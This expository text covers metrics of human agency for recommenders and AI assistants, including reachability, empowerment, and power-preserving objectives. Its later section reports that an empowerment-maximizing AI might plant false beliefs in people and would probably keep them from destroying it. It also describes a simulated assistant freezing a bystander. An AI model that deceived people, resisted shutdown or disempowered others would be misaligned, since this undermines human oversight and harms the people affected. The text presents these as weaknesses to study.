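Applying von Foerster's rule requires a way to count choices. *Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) provides one for recommender systems, based on what a user could make the system show her. An item is reachable for a user if some allowed change to her own ratings would make the system recommend it to her. Her recourse is the share of unseen items she can reach. A library's availability is the share of its items that at least one user can reach.

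Many recommenders, like Dean and Morgenstern's model, predict a rating by multiplying each of a viewer's tastes by the matching attribute of the item and adding up the results. Suppose the video site rates its clips on repair and cooking. A repair clip has the values (1, 0), a cooking clip (0, 1), and a clip about building kitchen shelves (0.4, 0.4). A viewer whose taste for both subjects is 1 gets predictions of 1, 1 and 0.8. If her taste for repair rises to 3, they become 3, 1 and 1.6. As long as neither taste is negative, the shelf clip never comes first, so a site that shows only its top clip will never show it. Dean and colleagues proved more generally that if all the items are plotted by their attributes, such a system can recommend only those at the outer corners of the cloud of points.

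In tests using 10 million ratings of 10,681 films, about 60 percent of the films passed a quick test for availability when the model used 16 attributes per film, and about 99 percent passed when it used 256 or 512. The test can miss some available films, so these figures are minimums. The films that failed had fewer ratings and lower average ratings, and they will attract few new ratings if a system never recommends them.

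Users also have to control more ratings in larger models. If every film is available, a user can reach all of them by controlling as many sufficiently different ratings as the model has attributes, which is 16 in the smallest model and 512 in the largest. When users could react only to five new films, the smaller models gave them more recourse, and five random films gave them slightly more than the five with the highest predicted ratings.

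Many recommenders choose partly at random, so Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a probability:

ρ* = the highest chance of seeing item i that user u can bring about by her own actions

The lift is ρ*, the highest chance a viewer could reach by changing some ratings, divided by her present chance. If she now has a 5 percent chance of seeing a cooking clip and could raise it to at most 40 percent, the lift is 8.

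Suppose a site shows its top clip 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random from 999 others. A viewer who can move a clip to the top has a 90 percent chance of seeing it. The chance is about one in 10,000 for a clip she can't move there. The site could truthfully say that every viewer may see every clip, but ρ* would show the difference. Curmei and colleagues want to use such measures to find users an algorithm has "pigeonholed", the word some listeners in the music player experiment used about themselves.

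Both measures depend only on how the recommender would respond, so they don't require a theory of how people behave, but they also can't detect a change in the person. For example, a viewer who has lost all interest in cooking after a year of repair clips may still be able to reach every cooking clip.

### Counting choices in bits

Reachability applies to the items on one site. Empowerment, a measure that Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, applies to any setting in which actions have effects. It is the channel capacity between a person's actions A and the later state of the world S′:

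C = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

I is the mutual information, the number of bits someone would learn about the resulting state by seeing the action. The maximum is over all ways of choosing among the actions. If four buttons on a page lead to four different clips, the viewer has two bits of empowerment. If two of the buttons lead to the same clip, she has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and if all four do, she has none.

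Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used this idea to train a coding assistant. Channel capacity is hard to compute for text, so they used the predictability of the code as a proxy, since typing predictable code gives the programmer little influence over the program. They trained the assistant to write the longest continuation to which a language model assigned a high enough probability and then stop, so that the programmer makes the next real decision.

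In a study with 18 programmers, 78 percent preferred this assistant to an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit. They accepted 8.08 percent of its suggestions and 6.18 percent of the other's. But it made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, so on average each person accepted about 17 from it and 21 from the other. A simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192 percent higher with this assistant than with a conventionally trained one. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, and the study did not measure whether people ended up with more choices. But the assistant was trained on existing programs rather than users' approval, so its training did not reward it for pleasing programmers or changing what they wanted.

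Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count goals instead of actions. They define a person's power as

log₂ of the sum of C(g)² over all possible goals g

where C(g) is her chance of reaching goal g, discounted for delay. (The exponent is adjustable, but they argue for 2.) Two goals that she can certainly reach give her one bit. Four goals that she has a 50 percent chance of reaching give log₂(4 × 0.25), which is zero bits. An assistant with this objective doesn't need to know what she wants, and it earns nothing by making her want something easier. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, had already worked out algorithms for an earlier version. The newer paper proves results about small models and leaves experiments for later work.

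### When more choices are worse

Von Foerster's rule sets no limit on the number of choices, but people can have too many. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power accounts for this because it includes the mistakes people make, which are more common with longer menus. Suppose a viewer is ten times as likely to pick the clip she wants as any particular other clip. With three clips on the page, she gets the one she wants 83 percent of the time, and her power is 1.06 bits. With nine clips, her success rate falls to 56 percent, but her power rises to 1.47 bits. With 30 clips, her power drops to 0.98 bits, less than with three. Heitzig and Potham prove that the best menu in such cases has about e^β − 1 options, where e^β is how many times as likely she is to pick the option she wants as any particular other option.

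The next objection is that giving one person more options can leave another with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that helps a user in a small grid of walls and boxes while a bystander pursues their own goals. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

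| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

An assistant can harm bystanders while serving its user well by either standard. When the assistants were powerful, the empowering one did much less harm than the goal-inferring one. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander to stop movements that got in the user's way, while the empowering assistant's calculations already allowed for random movement. The 27 percent figure may be too low, because an assistant that acts at random presumably also freezes the bystander sometimes.

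Yang and colleagues then tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Of 106 layouts where the assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned less reward, and no fact determines how much weight to give each person's empowerment.

Heitzig and Potham reply with a formula for combining people's power that favors those who have least. Its parameter ξ (xi) sets how strongly it does so. If everyone has one bit, no gain to k other people can make up for taking away one person's only bit, provided that

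k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

Protecting each viewer in a group of 200 against the other 199 requires a ξ of at least log₂ 200, or about 7.64. With a billion users, ξ must be at least about 30. Designers can use the formula to see exactly what a choice of ξ means, but they still have to make that choice.

The count also depends on who does the counting. If the site adds a thousand nearly identical repair clips, someone counting carelessly would record a thousand new choices. Counting goals helps only if someone has first listed the goals and decided which ones differ. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that designers could mislead themselves by choosing convenient lists, and that it may be unclear who counts as human. Von Foerster would say that whoever counts is responsible for the count, which is true but doesn't produce a list. Pask's approach suggests making one by asking viewers what they want to be able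 to find.

Counting goals does not rule out unwanted influence either. Heitzig and Potham expect that their system might give people false beliefs about one another if true beliefs would make them cooperate badly. The system would usually let people pause it but would probably stop them from destroying it, since they would then permanently lose its help. And if Bob can reach as many goals after his conversion as before, the measure gives no reason to object to the conversion.

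### Monday at the video site

The site's engineers could begin by writing down which row of Carroll and colleagues' table their metric belongs to and who chose it. If they train the system to maximize only the next click, they are using the myopic objective. If they plan to switch to total clicks over three months, they are moving to the real-time objective, which rewarded converting Bob. Somebody should have to justify that change with more than a rise in the metric, because the metric can also rise when the system changes what people want.

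The engineers could also run a reachability check the same day, since it needs only the model. For each of 1,000 randomly chosen viewers, they would compute how high the viewer could raise the chance of being shown a cooking clip by changing ten ratings. If an update lowered the typical figure from 40 percent to 10 percent, they would hold the update back even if it predicted clicks better. Viewers should help choose the subjects to check. If large parts of the library proved unreachable, the engineers could try a model with more attributes or let viewers edit more of their history.

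For a feature likely to change habits, the team could ask people about it before and after they use it. Suppose the site plans an autoplay feature that doubles viewing. Beforehand, 30 percent of viewers say they would want it. After three months, 80 percent of a randomly chosen group who got it are glad to have it, while 35 percent of those who didn't get it say they would want it. The feature has raised approval by about 45 percentage points. A team that asked only afterward would turn autoplay on for everyone, but with both answers it could offer autoplay only to people who ask for it, let each of them set a date for it to switch off, and ask them again then.

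A team that builds a chat assistant needs at least one release test that the assistant can't pass by winning approval. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes such tests, one of which has a simulated student ask for guidance but not the answer. The assistant scores well if it gives real help and leaves the last step to the student.
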